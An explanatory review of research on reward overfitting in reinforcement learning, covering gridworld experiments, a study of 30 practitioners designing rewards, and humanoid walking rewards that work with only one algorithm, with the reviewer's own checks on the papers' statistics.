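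They ran each algorithm at a single group of settings. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running such experiments, distinguishes between studying an algorithm across its settings, tuning it to see the best it can do, and simulating how someone would deploy it. Using one fixed group of settings is closest to the last, if practitioners use the defaults. In the original version of the task, Singh and colleagues tried each reward with several learning rates and exploration rates and kept its best score, so a reward that needed a lower learning rate could get one. Fixed settings put such a reward at a disadvantage, and the 107 rewards range in size from numbers below 1 to [−100, −55, 50, 100]. Some of the failures might disappear if someone retuned the learning rate or rescaled the rewards.

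### Whether the best reward changes

The second hypothesis was that the best reward in one context can be suboptimal in another. In the first round of training, the top-scoring reward differed in every pair of settings compared. This is weak evidence on its own, because the top scorer among thousands of rewards would probably also change if the experiment were repeated at the same setting with ten new agents.

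The repeat runs are more informative. Booth and colleagues took the winner for one setting and compared it with each of the top three rewards from another setting, using 1,000 new agents per reward. In 16 of 18 comparisons the local winner was significantly better. The scores of the four winners were as follows, with dashes where the paper gives no repeat runs:

| Winning reward | Setting where it won | Score at γ = 0.99 | Score at γ = 0.8 | Score at γ = 0.5 | Score at learning rate 0.25 |
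|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | standard settings | 49 | 54 | 50 | 27 |
| [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] | γ = 0.8 | 41 | 44 | – | – |
| [−1, −1, 0, 1] | γ = 0.5 | 30 | – | 49 | – |
| [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | learning rate 0.25 | 44 | – | – | 38 |

The paper gives too little attention to the two exceptions. In both, the reward that came first at γ = 0.99 was tested at a different γ. It beat the supposed best reward at γ = 0.8 by ten steps and did about as well as the supposed best at γ = 0.5. So [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] was not really the best reward at γ = 0.8 and came first only by chance over ten runs. This is direct evidence that the first-round rankings are unreliable, at least near the top.

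The reward that transferred well across discount factors, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], is the task metric [0, 0, 1, 1] multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 at every step. Neither change affects which policy is best, because all episodes last 200 steps. The small negative offset probably helps the agent explore, as in the corridor example.

This reward did not transfer to the higher learning rate, where it scored 27 and [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] scored 38. At the standard learning rate, it had scored higher, 49 to 44. Only the learning rate changed, and each score is based on 1,000 agents, so this reversal is probably the experiment's cleanest evidence of reward overfitting. The loss is also large enough to concern a designer, since a team that tuned its reward at a learning rate of 0.05 and then moved to 0.25 would get 11 fewer sated steps than the 38 possible with another reward.

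A designer working at only one setting cannot foresee such a loss. At γ = 0.99, the rewards [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] and [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] both score between 49 and 50. At γ = 0.5, the first still scores 50, but the second scores 5.

The best of the 107 rewards differed between algorithms in five of six pairs. Booth and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons with more agents, so luck could explain some of the differences. In the sixth pair, PPO and A2C, the best reward for both was the plain task metric [0, 0, 1, 1]. This goes against the usual expectation that a designer has to shape the reward to get good results, and contrasts with the very poor result that Singh and colleagues got from the most literal reward with Q-learning. PPO and A2C choose actions at random from probabilities they learn, and in this experiment both also received a bonus for keeping those choices varied,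 so they may have explored enough without a negative offset.

### How far the rankings agree

Individual failures show that overfitting can happen. To find out how common it is, Booth and colleagues ranked all the rewards by score in each context and compared the rankings. Their third hypothesis was that the rankings would be uncorrelated.

They used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of rewards. If C is the number of pairs that both contexts put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then without ties

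$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. Identical rankings give τ = 1, and unrelated rankings give a τ near 0, with about half the pairs in the same order. The paper's version also corrects for ties.

| Contexts compared | Number of rewards | τ | Pairs ranked alike | Printed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 53.5% | < 0.01 |
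| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% | < 0.01 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 55.5% | < 0.01 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% | 0.62 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 56.5% | 0.08 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% | 0.29 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 49.5% | 0.87 |
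| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% | 0.41 |

If we take these numbers at face value, knowing which of two rewards works better at γ = 0.99 helps predict which works better at γ = 0.8 hardly better than chance. Booth and colleagues count a τ with an absolute value below 0.1 as no correlation and one below 0.2 as weak, and conclude that the hypothesis holds in every comparison except the one between PPO and A2C.

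The numbers would also be low if the scores were noisy. Each score is an average over ten agents, and each agent has its own placement of food and water. If half of the placements were as easy as the easiest one and half as hard as the hardest, the average score of ten perfect players would have a standard deviation of about 9 steps. The true mix is less extreme, but differences in learning add noise. In the repeat runs, the scores of good rewards often differed by no more than 9 steps. Placement would matter less if the code reused the same ten placements for every reward, but the paper doesn't mention whether it did.

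A simple model shows how much noise can lower τ. Suppose that two contexts have exactly the same true ranking. Let V be the variance of the true scores across rewards and N the variance of the noise, and assume both are normally distributed. The expected correlation between the measured rankings is

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{V}{V+N}\right)$$

If the noise has the same variance as the true scores, τ is 0.33 instead of 1. A τ of 0.07 would require noise with about eight times the variance of the true scores. That seems too much, since some true scores are near 5 and others near 50. The disagreement between settings is probably due partly to noise and partly to real differences, but the printed results aren't enough to separate the two.

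Booth and colleagues could have measured this noise by training a second group of ten agents per reward at the same setting and calculating τ between the two rankings. If this repeat gave 0.9, a τ of 0.07 across discount factors would mean that the rankings change almost completely. If it gave 0.2, most of the disagreement could be noise. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports such a repeat. Booth and colleagues released their code and data, so if the files include the scores of individual agents, anyone could split each group of ten in half and estimate the noise without training more agents.

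The comparisons of algorithms have a further difficulty, because 107 rewards are not many. Under the assumption of no relation, the standard error of τ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

which is about 0.066 for n = 107. A non-significant result means only that the data don't rule out a τ of zero. For PPO and DDQN, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 0.09. That does exclude a strong agreement between the measured rankings, so the low values are informative even with high p-values. But the interval covers only the sampling of rewards, and noise in the scores could still be hiding a stronger agreement between the true rankings. The problem is probably worst for A2C, since nearly all its scores lie between 0 and about 12 and small random differences decide their order.

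Some printed p-values also don't fit the sample sizes. With 5,196 rewards, the standard error is about 0.009, so a τ of 0.04 is more than four standard errors from zero. Its p-value should be about 0.00002, but the paper reports 0.07, which would fit roughly 900 rewards. With 107 rewards, a τ of 0.25 should give about 0.0001 instead of 0.01, and a τ of 0.13 about 0.05 instead of 0.08. The tests may have used smaller samples than the table lists, or the p-values may have been miscalculated. With correct p-values, several weak correlations would be more statistically significant but no stronger.

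### Agreement among the best rewards

Kendall's τ gives every pair of rewards equal weight, including pairs in which both fail. Designers only care about the top of the ranking, where the algorithms agree much more than the table suggests. Plots in the appendix highlight the nine best of the 107 rewards for each of PPO, A2C and DDQN. PPO and A2C share seven of their nine, and DDQN shares at least three with each of them. If the rankings were unrelated, two lists of nine would share fewer than one reward on average.

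Three rewards appear on all three lists: [0, 0, 5.5, 10], [−0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 1] and [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10]. By chance, at least one reward would appear on all three in only about one in 16 such experiments. This comparison is not a formal test, because the 107 rewards include near-duplicates such as [0, 0, 5, 10] and [0, 0, 5.5, 10], which tend to do well together. Still, the overlap is hard to reconcile with PPO and DDQN ranking rewards independently, as their τ of −0.04 would suggest.

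The last of the three, [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10], is again the plain task metric, multiplied by 10.5 with 0.5 subtracted. It is also the reward that scored about 60 with Q-learning, so it was a good choice with all four algorithms, at least compared with the alternatives, although A2C got only 12 sated steps per episode with it.

This agreement may depend on how easy the task is to express. Four numbers specify the Hungry Thirsty task exactly, and the plain metric rewards the agent often enough for it to learn. Rescaling the task metric would not help a robot arm with a sparse reward if the arm never reaches the button. Booth and colleagues list their use of a single environment as a limitation. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which reuses their practitioners' rewards, also uses a version of this gridworld.

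## Thirty practitioners design a reward for the same gridworld

The rewards in the large search came from a list of preset values, so no designer had chosen them for a particular learner. Booth and colleagues also watched 30 practitioners design a reward for Hungry Thirsty, the gridworld in which an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They wanted to know whether people working in their usual way end up with rewards that depend on the learner.

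### The participants and their hour

After two pilot sessions, the researchers recruited participants from four US research universities. To qualify, a person needed to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a class that covered it in depth. The 30 participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, 5 research master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates. Booth and colleagues call all of them experts, although passing such a class was enough to qualify.

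Each session lasted an hour and paid $40. Participants worked in a Jupyter notebook, an interactive page that runs code, where they chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They entered the reward as four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. During training, the notebook plotted the task metric and the return under the participant's own reward, along with a map of where the agent spent its time. Participants could also watch a trained agent for an episode. They talked through their reasoning as they worked, and the experimenter took notes.

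Each participant had to train at least three agents, though the experimenter said that retraining the same design three times would count. Five minutes before the end, participants submitted the reward, algorithm and settings that made up the best configuration they had tried. The researchers promised to train a new agent on that configuration and to pay another $10 if it finished in the top ten. The bonus depended only on how well the reward worked with the submitted algorithm and settings, so participants had no financial reason to test it with others.

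The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid. This shortened the walk between food and water from 5–16 steps to 3–9, depending on the placement. The notebook drew a new placement each time a participant trained an agent, so someone who trained one agent per reward was comparing rewards on different layouts. They could easily have kept a mediocre reward because the food happened to be close to the water when they tested it.

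All but two participants tried more than one reward, and the average was 4.1.

### Fifteen of 22 overfit

To test for overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained ten new agents per algorithm (DDQN, PPO and A2C) on every reward a participant had tried, each for 5,000 episodes at fixed settings. They counted a participant's final reward as overfit if, with at least one algorithm, another of that participant's rewards beat it by 20,000 sated steps in total over training. They excluded participants who had tried only one reward or whose final reward was invalid even in the easier layouts. Of the remaining 22 participants, 15 (68%) met the criterion for overfitting.

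One example is participant P20, who tried the reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] and later submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. The four numbers are the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. With DDQN, the first reward scored 138,092 and the submitted one 1,031, or about 28 sated steps per episode compared with 0.2.

Dividing the submitted reward by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is fairly close to the earlier reward. The notebook accepted only values from −1 to 1, so P20 presumably used a separate scaling factor, a setting that other participants mention. The collapse with DDQN may therefore come mostly from training on very large rewards at a learning rate that P20 did not choose.

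P20's final reward may even have been a good choice for another algorithm. A plot in Booth and colleagues' appendix includes it among the nine rewards with the largest performance gap between PPO and A2C. A2C did badly with almost every reward, so PPO probably did well with P20's. The paper doesn't report which algorithm P20 was using.

### What the 68% measures

A margin of 20,000 sated steps over 5,000 episodes is 4 steps per 200-step episode. This difference is modest, because an agent trained with a good reward can be sated for several dozen steps per episode.

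A more serious problem is that the test leaves out the participant's own algorithm and settings. The formal definition of overfitting requires the reward to beat the alternative in the context where the designer tuned it, but Booth and colleagues checked only whether it did worse in other contexts. If a participant submitted a reward that was worse than an earlier attempt with every learner, including their own, the criterion would count this bad choice as overfitting.

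The criterion is also easy to meet. Imagine a participant who tried four rewards and submits one at random, and suppose that the three test algorithms rank the four independently. The submitted reward comes first with any given algorithm a quarter of the time. If any margin counted, however small, the chance that another reward would beat it at least once would be

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3 = \tfrac{63}{64} \approx 98\%$$

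Even if all three algorithms ranked the rewards identically, a randomly chosen reward would perform worse than at least one other 75% of the time, so a high percentage can arise without tuning to a particular algorithm.

The 4-step margin lowers these figures, but it may be too narrow to filter out luck. Suppose all four rewards are equally good with every algorithm, and each ten-agent average has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 steps. By this criterion, 72% of participants would still count as overfit. With a standard deviation of 2 steps, 44% would. The paper doesn't report the real noise level, but 3 steps doesn't seem too high, given that one reward's DDQN score fell by 18 steps when Booth and colleagues retrained it.

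Booth and colleagues give a more reliable measure in their appendix. It averages each reward's score over the three algorithms and counts a participant's final reward as overfit if another of their rewards averaged at least 20,000 higher. By this measure, 11 of 24 participants (46%) overfit. One of them, P28, tried [−1, −0.1, 0, 1], which averaged 35,367, but later submitted [−1, −0.05, −0.25, 1], which averaged 8,793. Both rewards did poorly, since these averages work out to 7.1 and 1.8 in steps per episode.

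Averaging over 30 agents removes much of the noise. Under the same assumptions, with a standard deviation of 3 steps per ten agents, only about 12% of participants would meet the criterion by luck alone. That makes luck a less convincing explanation for the 46%, although with a standard deviation of 5 steps the share would be about a third. The 24 also seem to include the two people who tried only one reward and so could not meet the criterion. Without them, the figure would be 11 of 22, or half.

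(The counts don't quite match. The main text has 25 participants with rewards that were valid in the easier layouts, but the appendix excludes six people for invalid rewards, which leaves 24. The 22 in the main result fits the appendix's count.)

The alternative measure still leaves out the participant's own learner. The two results support the claim that many participants had already tried a reward that would have worked better for other standard learners than the one they submitted. In her doctoral thesis, *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, Booth (2024) makes the stronger claim that experts write rewards with respect to the algorithm. That may well be true, given how much the learner mattered in the computational experiments, but the study doesn't show that participants made their choices in order to fit the algorithm.

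The missing test would have taken fairly little compute. Thirty participants wrote an average of 4.1 rewards each, or about 123 in total, so training ten agents on each reward with the participant's own learner takes about 1,230 runs. At the training times in the paper, one machine could do this in three to seven days. The results would show whether each participant's final reward was the best of those they had tried with their own learner, and how much of that advantage disappeared with a different learner.

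### Rewards that were valid only in easy layouts

The validity test uses the participant's own discount factor, unlike the overfitting test. Booth and colleagues compared the best policy under each submitted reward with the best policy under the plain task metric at γ = 0.99. They ran both policies for 100 episodes and called the reward valid if both averaged the same number of sated steps. A reward fails this strict test whether its best policy misses an occasional meal or never eats.

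Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were in opposite corners. Those 14 rewards encoded the task in all layouts. They were 4 of the 12 on the six-by-six grid and 10 of the 18 on the four-by-four grid. Participants knew from the instructions that the corners were random.

Participant P23 submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which was valid for adjacent corners but not for opposite ones. The ranking of the four states looks reasonable, with a small penalty for the worst state and the highest reward for the best. A simplified calculation, not from the paper, shows why the reward fails for opposite corners.

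Suppose the agent has just drunk and is hungry but not thirsty. It earns 0.5 per step whether it stays at the water and keeps drinking or walks to food k steps away, so the walk out loses no reward. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step, so the agent arrives without thirst with probability q = 0.9ᵏ. It then eats for ten steps on average, earning 1 per step instead of 0.5. Whenever it gets thirsty, whether at the food or on the way there, it has to walk back. Each step back earns −0.05 instead of 0.5, a loss of 0.55. The average number of steps back is (1 − q)/0.1.

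| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving without thirst (q) | 0.729 | 0.387 |
| Average number of meals (10q) | 7.29 | 3.87 |
| Gain from meals, at 0.5 each | 3.645 | 1.937 |
| Average number of steps back, thirsty | 2.71 | 6.13 |
| Loss on the way back, at 0.55 each | 1.491 | 3.369 |
| Net gain over staying at the water | 2.154 | −1.432 |

A trip to the food earns about 2.15 more than staying at the water when the food is 3 steps away, but about 1.43 less when it is 9 steps away. At 9 steps, the agent does best by drinking forever and never eating, which earns about 100 in reward per episode. The calculation ignores discounting, the end of the episode and the occasional thirsty step at the water, and it treats every meal as earning the full 1. Its results still match the paper's on which layouts fail.

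In the general notation [a, b, c, d], the same calculation gives

$$\text{gain from a trip} = 10\,\big[\,q\,d + (1-q)\,a - b\,\big]$$

A trip is worthwhile only if b, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, is below a weighted average of the best and worst states' rewards. The weights depend on the distance, which a designer who only compares states has no reason to consider.

Several participants gave the worst state −1 and the best state 1. With those values, b must be below 0.46 when food is 3 steps away, below 0.18 at 5 steps, below −0.23 at 9 steps, and below −0.63 at 16 steps. A mildly negative b therefore fails on the longer walks. P28's submitted reward, with b = −0.05, loses about 1.75 per trip when the food is 9 steps away.

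The problem is easy to avoid by setting a and b equal and d higher. The gain is then 10q(d − a), which is positive at any distance. The plain metric [0, 0, 1, 1] has this property, as do the three rewards that were among the nine best for each of PPO, A2C and DDQN, such as [−0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 1]. A separate penalty for thirst is then unnecessary, because a thirsty agent can't eat and so already loses reward.

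### Rating states instead of adding up rewards

To find out how participants arrived at such rewards, Booth and colleagues used thematic analysis, a method for finding patterns in interviews and transcripts. They gave each statement a short summary, called a code, then grouped the 990 codes into 212 narrow themes and those themes into 10 broad ones.

Of the 30 participants, 83% described rating how good it was to be in each state and using the ratings as rewards. P25, for instance, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should get 1, that being both was worst and should get −1, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The resulting reward was [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1].

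P25's reward ranks the states fairly sensibly, since an agent that isn't thirsty can at least eat when it reaches food. But the algorithm adds up rewards, and an agent at the water can keep collecting 0.3 per step. Booth and colleagues report that the best policy under this reward is to drink indefinitely. By the simplified formula, a trip to food 9 steps away loses about 5.25, but a trip to food 3 steps away gains about 1.6. They may therefore mean the harder layouts, or P25 may have chosen a low discount factor.

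Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate or how often the agent would visit a state. One of them, P5, noticed that a large penalty for being hungry and thirsty would also punish the agent on its way back to the water. Another, P23, warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. P23 added that a negative reward for being both hungry and thirsty would make this worse. Yet P23 submitted that same combination, with 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.05 for being both. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps P23 had seen an agent do well with that reward, and the instructions were to submit whichever configuration worked best.

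Booth and colleagues conclude that neglecting accumulation was the main cause of invalid rewards. The arithmetic makes this plausible, but the published percentages don't establish it. If 25 participants rated states and 16 submitted invalid rewards, at least nine of those who rated states submitted valid ones. P23 thought about accumulation and still submitted an invalid reward. A stronger test would compare the share of invalid rewards among participants who mentioned accumulation with the share among those who didn't, but the paper doesn't give these figures.

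The notebook may also have encouraged the habit. Participants had to enter a number for each of the four states listed, and most people would probably do that by rating the states. Someone writing a reward in code might start from an event, such as eating, and leave everything else at zero. On the other hand, Booth and colleagues point out that Knox and Stone found a similar focus on the immediate step in 2015, among non-experts who trained agents with feedback. In his lecture slides, Knox asks whether the word "reward" is part of the problem. In everyday use, a reward is a judgment of something just done, and few people would expect a learner to plan around the running total.

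Nearly all participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although Booth and colleagues say that every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain task metric. That metric was the best of the 107 practitioner rewards with both PPO and A2C at the standard settings, so participants using either had little to gain from shaping. The notebook's form may again have influenced them, but in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 participants also chose dense rewards over sparse ones for a simulated moon landing.

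Sixteen participants pointed to a specific error at least once before they changed their reward. Others relied on what they had picked up from colleagues or papers. P25 decided to rescale the rewards after hearing "that reward scaling is pretty important", and P27 argued that the scaling factor should be large because the agent would rarely find food. Participants often switched between this kind of reasoning and simply trying something.

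### How far the results carry over

The study used one toy task, and 29 of its 30 participants were students. The 68% overfitting figure is based on 22 people, so sampling error alone gives it a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 84%. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* later tested another 11 practitioners, but on a modified version of the same gridworld.

Participants also had only an hour, which was enough time for about four rewards. With more time, some would probably have noticed an agent that stood at the water and never ate. But more time could also make overfitting worse, since each round of tuning is another chance to fit the reward to the particular learner. We can't tell from the study which effect is larger.

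In a separate survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 15 said they had used someone else's reward, such as a published one, when writing their first version. Such a reward may already be tuned to the learning algorithm its author used. Also, 15 of the 24 said they had shaped their most recent reward, compared with 29 of 30 in the gridworld study, so the notebook task may have led people to shape more readily than they usually do. But the survey answers are self-reports, and some respondents may not have thought of their extra terms as shaping.

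The validity test also relied on an exact task metric, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not easily extend to tasks where such a metric is hard to specify. In those tasks, a designer would have to notice an invalid reward from the agent's behaviour.

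## Humanoid walking rewards swapped between two algorithms

Humanoid walking lacks an exact metric. Software can measure whether a robot stays upright and reaches the commanded speed, but its movements must also be smooth enough for real motors, and engineers mostly judge that by watching. Seo and colleagues faced this problem in May 2025 while developing FastTD3, a learning algorithm for robots. They had a walking reward that suited PPO and wrote another for FastTD3, then tried each reward with both algorithms. Each reward produced a good gait only with its own algorithm.

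### How PPO and FastTD3 learn

PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from fresh data. It runs the current policy in many simulated copies of the robot, uses the results for a few updates and then discards them. FastTD3, which is off-policy, stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples of 32,768 steps, including steps from earlier versions of the policy.

PPO's policy samples commands from a probability distribution, while FastTD3's always gives the same command in the same situation, so FastTD3 adds noise during training to make the robot explore. FastTD3 uses two critics to estimate the Q-values of commands and shifts the policy towards commands with higher estimates.

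PPO has long been the standard choice for training robots in simulation because it learns quickly when thousands of simulations run in parallel. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) notes that widely used training software often supports only PPO. Researchers therefore probably tuned most existing walking rewards by trial and error with PPO.

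### Results of the swap

Seo and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with PPO and FastTD3. With the existing reward, the two algorithms produced noticeably different gaits, and the FastTD3 robot jerked its arms. The researchers strengthened the penalty terms until the FastTD3 robot walked smoothly, which didn't take long because FastTD3 trains fast. They then trained PPO on the new reward.

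| | Trained with PPO | Trained with FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-tuned reward | Natural walking gait | Abrupt arm movements, unfit for a real robot |
| FastTD3-tuned reward (stronger penalties) | Slow to train, walks too slowly to be usable | Smooth, stable gait |

This is a crossover. If S(R, A) is the task-metric score of reward R with algorithm A, and R_P and R_F are the rewards tuned for PPO and FastTD3, a crossover requires

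$$S(R_P, \text{PPO}) > S(R_F, \text{PPO})$$

$$S(R_F, \text{FastTD3}) > S(R_P, \text{FastTD3})$$

Each line compares two rewards under the same algorithm. An algorithm that was simply worse at walking would score lower with both rewards, but that alone could not change which reward scored higher.

A crossover also implies overfitting as Booth and colleagues define it, at least if PPO and FastTD3 are the only learners of interest and count equally. Each reward wins with its own algorithm, so whichever has the lower average over both algorithms is overfit (unless they tie). Seo and colleagues judged the gaits by eye and give no scores, so we can't tell which reward that is. They had also tuned one of the rewards themselves. The differences they describe are large enough that bias probably doesn't explain them, but the result would have been much stronger if the viewers hadn't known which reward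 produced each gait.

### Possible causes

Seo and colleagues hypothesize that existing rewards are typically tuned for PPO and that other algorithms may need rewards with a different structure. This doesn't explain why FastTD3 in particular moved the arms abruptly.

The jerky gait may earn a higher return than the natural one under the PPO-tuned reward, for instance because swinging the arms hard helps the robot balance and incurs little penalty. The reward would then be faulty, and PPO would have produced the natural gait only because it didn't find the higher-scoring one. Alternatively, the natural gait may earn more, in which case FastTD3 failed to find it. Calculating the return of both finished policies under the PPO-tuned reward would show which explanation is right, without any further training. Seo and colleagues don't report this calculation, though they note that return may not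 capture how useful a policy is in practice.

They attribute PPO's slow walk to the stronger penalties. But FastTD3 trained with the same penalties and produced a gait they liked, so the penalties can't be the whole cause. PPO must also have had more trouble learning with them.

The randomness of PPO's policy might be part of that trouble. Walking rewards often penalise sudden changes in the commands to the joints. Suppose the penalty is w times the squared change in each command, summed over n joints, and the policy's commands vary at random with standard deviation σ, independently at each step. The randomness alone then costs an average of

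$$2\,w\,n\,\sigma^{2}$$

per step. With 20 joints and σ = 0.3, this is 3.6w. Tripling w triples the cost, and PPO can reduce it by making its policy less random, which also reduces exploration. FastTD3 explores with noise as well, but its critics estimate the return of the policy largely without that noise, so the effect should be weaker. This is speculation, because Seo and colleagues don't specify which penalties they strengthened. Differences in reward scale or in the range of values the critic can represent could matter too.

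### Whether simpler rewards depend less on the learner

Seven months later, several of the same researchers instead used fewer than ten reward terms in the 15-minute recipe, adding a term only if the robot needed it. Rewards for humanoid walking often have more than 20 terms, including detailed rules for posture and foot placement. The recipe rewards the robot for following the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting its feet to a suitable height, and staying upright. It penalizes extreme postures, badly placed feet, a tilted torso and sudden changes in the robot's own commands.

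The researchers wanted this set of terms to be nearly identical across algorithms and robots. They report that it worked with PPO, FastTD3 and FastSAC (a version of SAC with similar changes for speed), and on the Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids. This is some evidence that not every algorithm needs its own walking reward.

Simpler rewards should transfer better because each term adds a weight that the designer can adjust to fit the reward to one learner. With three candidate values per weight, nine terms allow about 20,000 combinations and 20 terms allow about 3.5 billion. A designer with 20 terms tries only a tiny fraction of the combinations, but still has far more freedom to correct for one algorithm's tendencies.

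But a simple reward doesn't always transfer. The gridworld rewards had only four numbers, and their ranking still reversed when the learning rate changed. A short reward also specifies less of the behaviour. If no term covers the arms, their movement depends on the learner, and the PPO-tuned reward may have failed with FastTD3 for this reason. The researchers say they don't aim to enforce a particular style, so they would presumably accept some variation in gait.

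Their results don't show how much variation there was. The learning curves for walking plot how well the robots followed the commanded speed, so they give little information about how the robots moved their arms. By this measure, PPO learned more slowly than FastSAC and FastTD3, and it struggled when the simulation pushed the robot every one to three seconds. The researchers did not tune a separate reward for PPO, so we can't tell whether it would have done better with one.

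The learners had changed as well, so a simpler reward can't take all the credit for the improvement over May:

| Setting of FastTD3 | May 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest exploration noise | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Combining the two critics | Lower estimate | Average |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network | No | Yes |
| Weight decay, which keeps network weights small | 0.1 | 0.001 |

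The much smaller noise could have affected the gait by itself. The penalties were also changed to start small and grow during training as episodes became longer. An episode ends when the robot falls, so a learner that stays upright sooner also faces the full penalties sooner. This schedule may have helped PPO avoid the trouble it had with strong penalties in May. If so, the recipe transfers partly because the reward adapts to each learner's progress, and a designer who copied the final weights without the schedule might get worse results.

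Some settings still depended on the task. In the FastSAC tests, a discount factor of 0.97 helped with walking, while 0.99 helped with motion tracking, in which the robot imitates a recorded human movement such as a dance. A reward loses nine-tenths of its weight after about 76 steps at 0.97 and 229 steps at 0.99, or 1.5 and 4.6 seconds at 50 steps per second, a common rate for such robots. The best target for the randomness of FastSAC's policy also differed between the two tasks. Both settings therefore have to be chosen again for a new task, and anyone who reuses the walking reward also needs its discount factor.

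### One reward with several algorithms

Researchers more often train several algorithms on a single reward. The results can differ widely, but this doesn't show that the reward is overfit.

Wang, Bianco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations*, trained a simulated sprinter with 136 muscles. Their reward was

$$r = r_{\text{speed}} - w\, r_{\text{pain}} + r_{\text{alive}}$$

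The speed term is the runner's forward velocity, the pain term adds up the forces that keep joints within their limits, and the last term is a fixed bonus for staying in the race. The runner covered about 100 m in 10 seconds when trained with FastTD3 or SAC. When trained with PPO, it took shorter strides and covered about 60 m, although each PPO training iteration used 24 times as many simulated steps.

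The reward may favour FastTD3, the default algorithm throughout the project. But PPO may just be worse at controlling 136 muscles, or its settings may have been poor. Testing a second reward with both algorithms would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the second reward gave 90 m with FastTD3 and 80 m with PPO (invented figures). The original reward, with 100 m and 60 m, would be better with FastTD3 but worse with PPO and worse on average (80 m compared with 85 m). It would then be overfit to FastTD3. If the second reward gave 90 m and 50 m instead, the original would be better with both algorithms, and this comparison would give no sign of overfitting.

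Overfitting seems less likely here than with a 20-term reward, because the formula has few weights to adjust. But Wang and colleagues also adjusted the simulated body. In the original model, one contact point under the heel gave unrealistic leverage and grip. They raised it and reduced its friction, after which policies relied less on landing on the heel. They also recalibrated several muscles that had produced excessive hip rotation. These changes are legitimate because they make the model more realistic. Still, a designer who revises the environment after watching one algorithm's behaviour can fit the environment to that algorithm, much as one can fit a reward.

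The simulator can affect the result too. When Wang and colleagues switched to the method that MuJoCo, another physics simulator, uses to compute contacts and joint limits, the gait became unstable. They suspect the new joint limits were too stiff. The pain term uses the forces at those limits, so the same formula may have given different penalties.

Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) compared PPO, SAC and TD3 (the algorithm on which FastTD3 is based) in *LocoMuJoCo*, a software library for training robots to imitate recorded motion. They trained a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid on 13 motion clips, with five runs per clip, or 65 per algorithm, using the same reward and settings file for all three. PPO had the highest average return, at about 1,530, followed by SAC at about 1,260 and TD3 at about 1,080. Episodes lasted about 900 to 925 steps with all three, so the gap comes mainly from differences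 in reward per step, not from falls.

In the 15-minute recipe, by contrast, FastSAC and FastTD3 matched or beat PPO at motion tracking. That comparison used a different humanoid and plotted performance against training time, and the researchers had tuned FastSAC and FastTD3 carefully. Al-Hafez and colleagues used one settings file for three algorithms, which may have suited PPO best. The rankings could therefore differ for reasons that have little to do with the rewards.

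Al-Hafez and colleagues warn that return and episode length don't show how closely a robot follows the recorded motion. Their library can measure this directly, for example as the average distance between the robot's joint positions and the recorded ones. However, they report only return and episode length for the three algorithms.

They did use the direct measures to compare two rewards with PPO. One was the usual reward for tracking the motion. The other came from GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), in which a second network learns to distinguish the robot's motion from the recorded motion, and the robot earns reward for motion that the network classifies as recorded. The median error in joint positions was about 1.8 times as high with the GAIL reward. The library's experiments therefore include several algorithms with one reward and several rewards with one algorithm, but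 testing for a crossover would also require training SAC or TD3 with the GAIL reward. A crossover would show that the better reward depends on the algorithm. Hand-tuning wouldn't be the cause, though, because GAIL learns its reward from data.

### Comparing algorithms on an inherited reward

Knox and colleagues' warning about unfair comparisons applies whenever researchers reuse an existing reward, even if they didn't tune it themselves. The invented scores below, which could be percentages of trials in which a robot walks well, illustrate how much the choice of reward can matter.

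| Algorithm | Reward tuned for X | Reward tuned for Y | Reward tuned for the algorithm in this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Y | 55 | 85 | 85 |
| X without one component | 65 | 50 | 78 |

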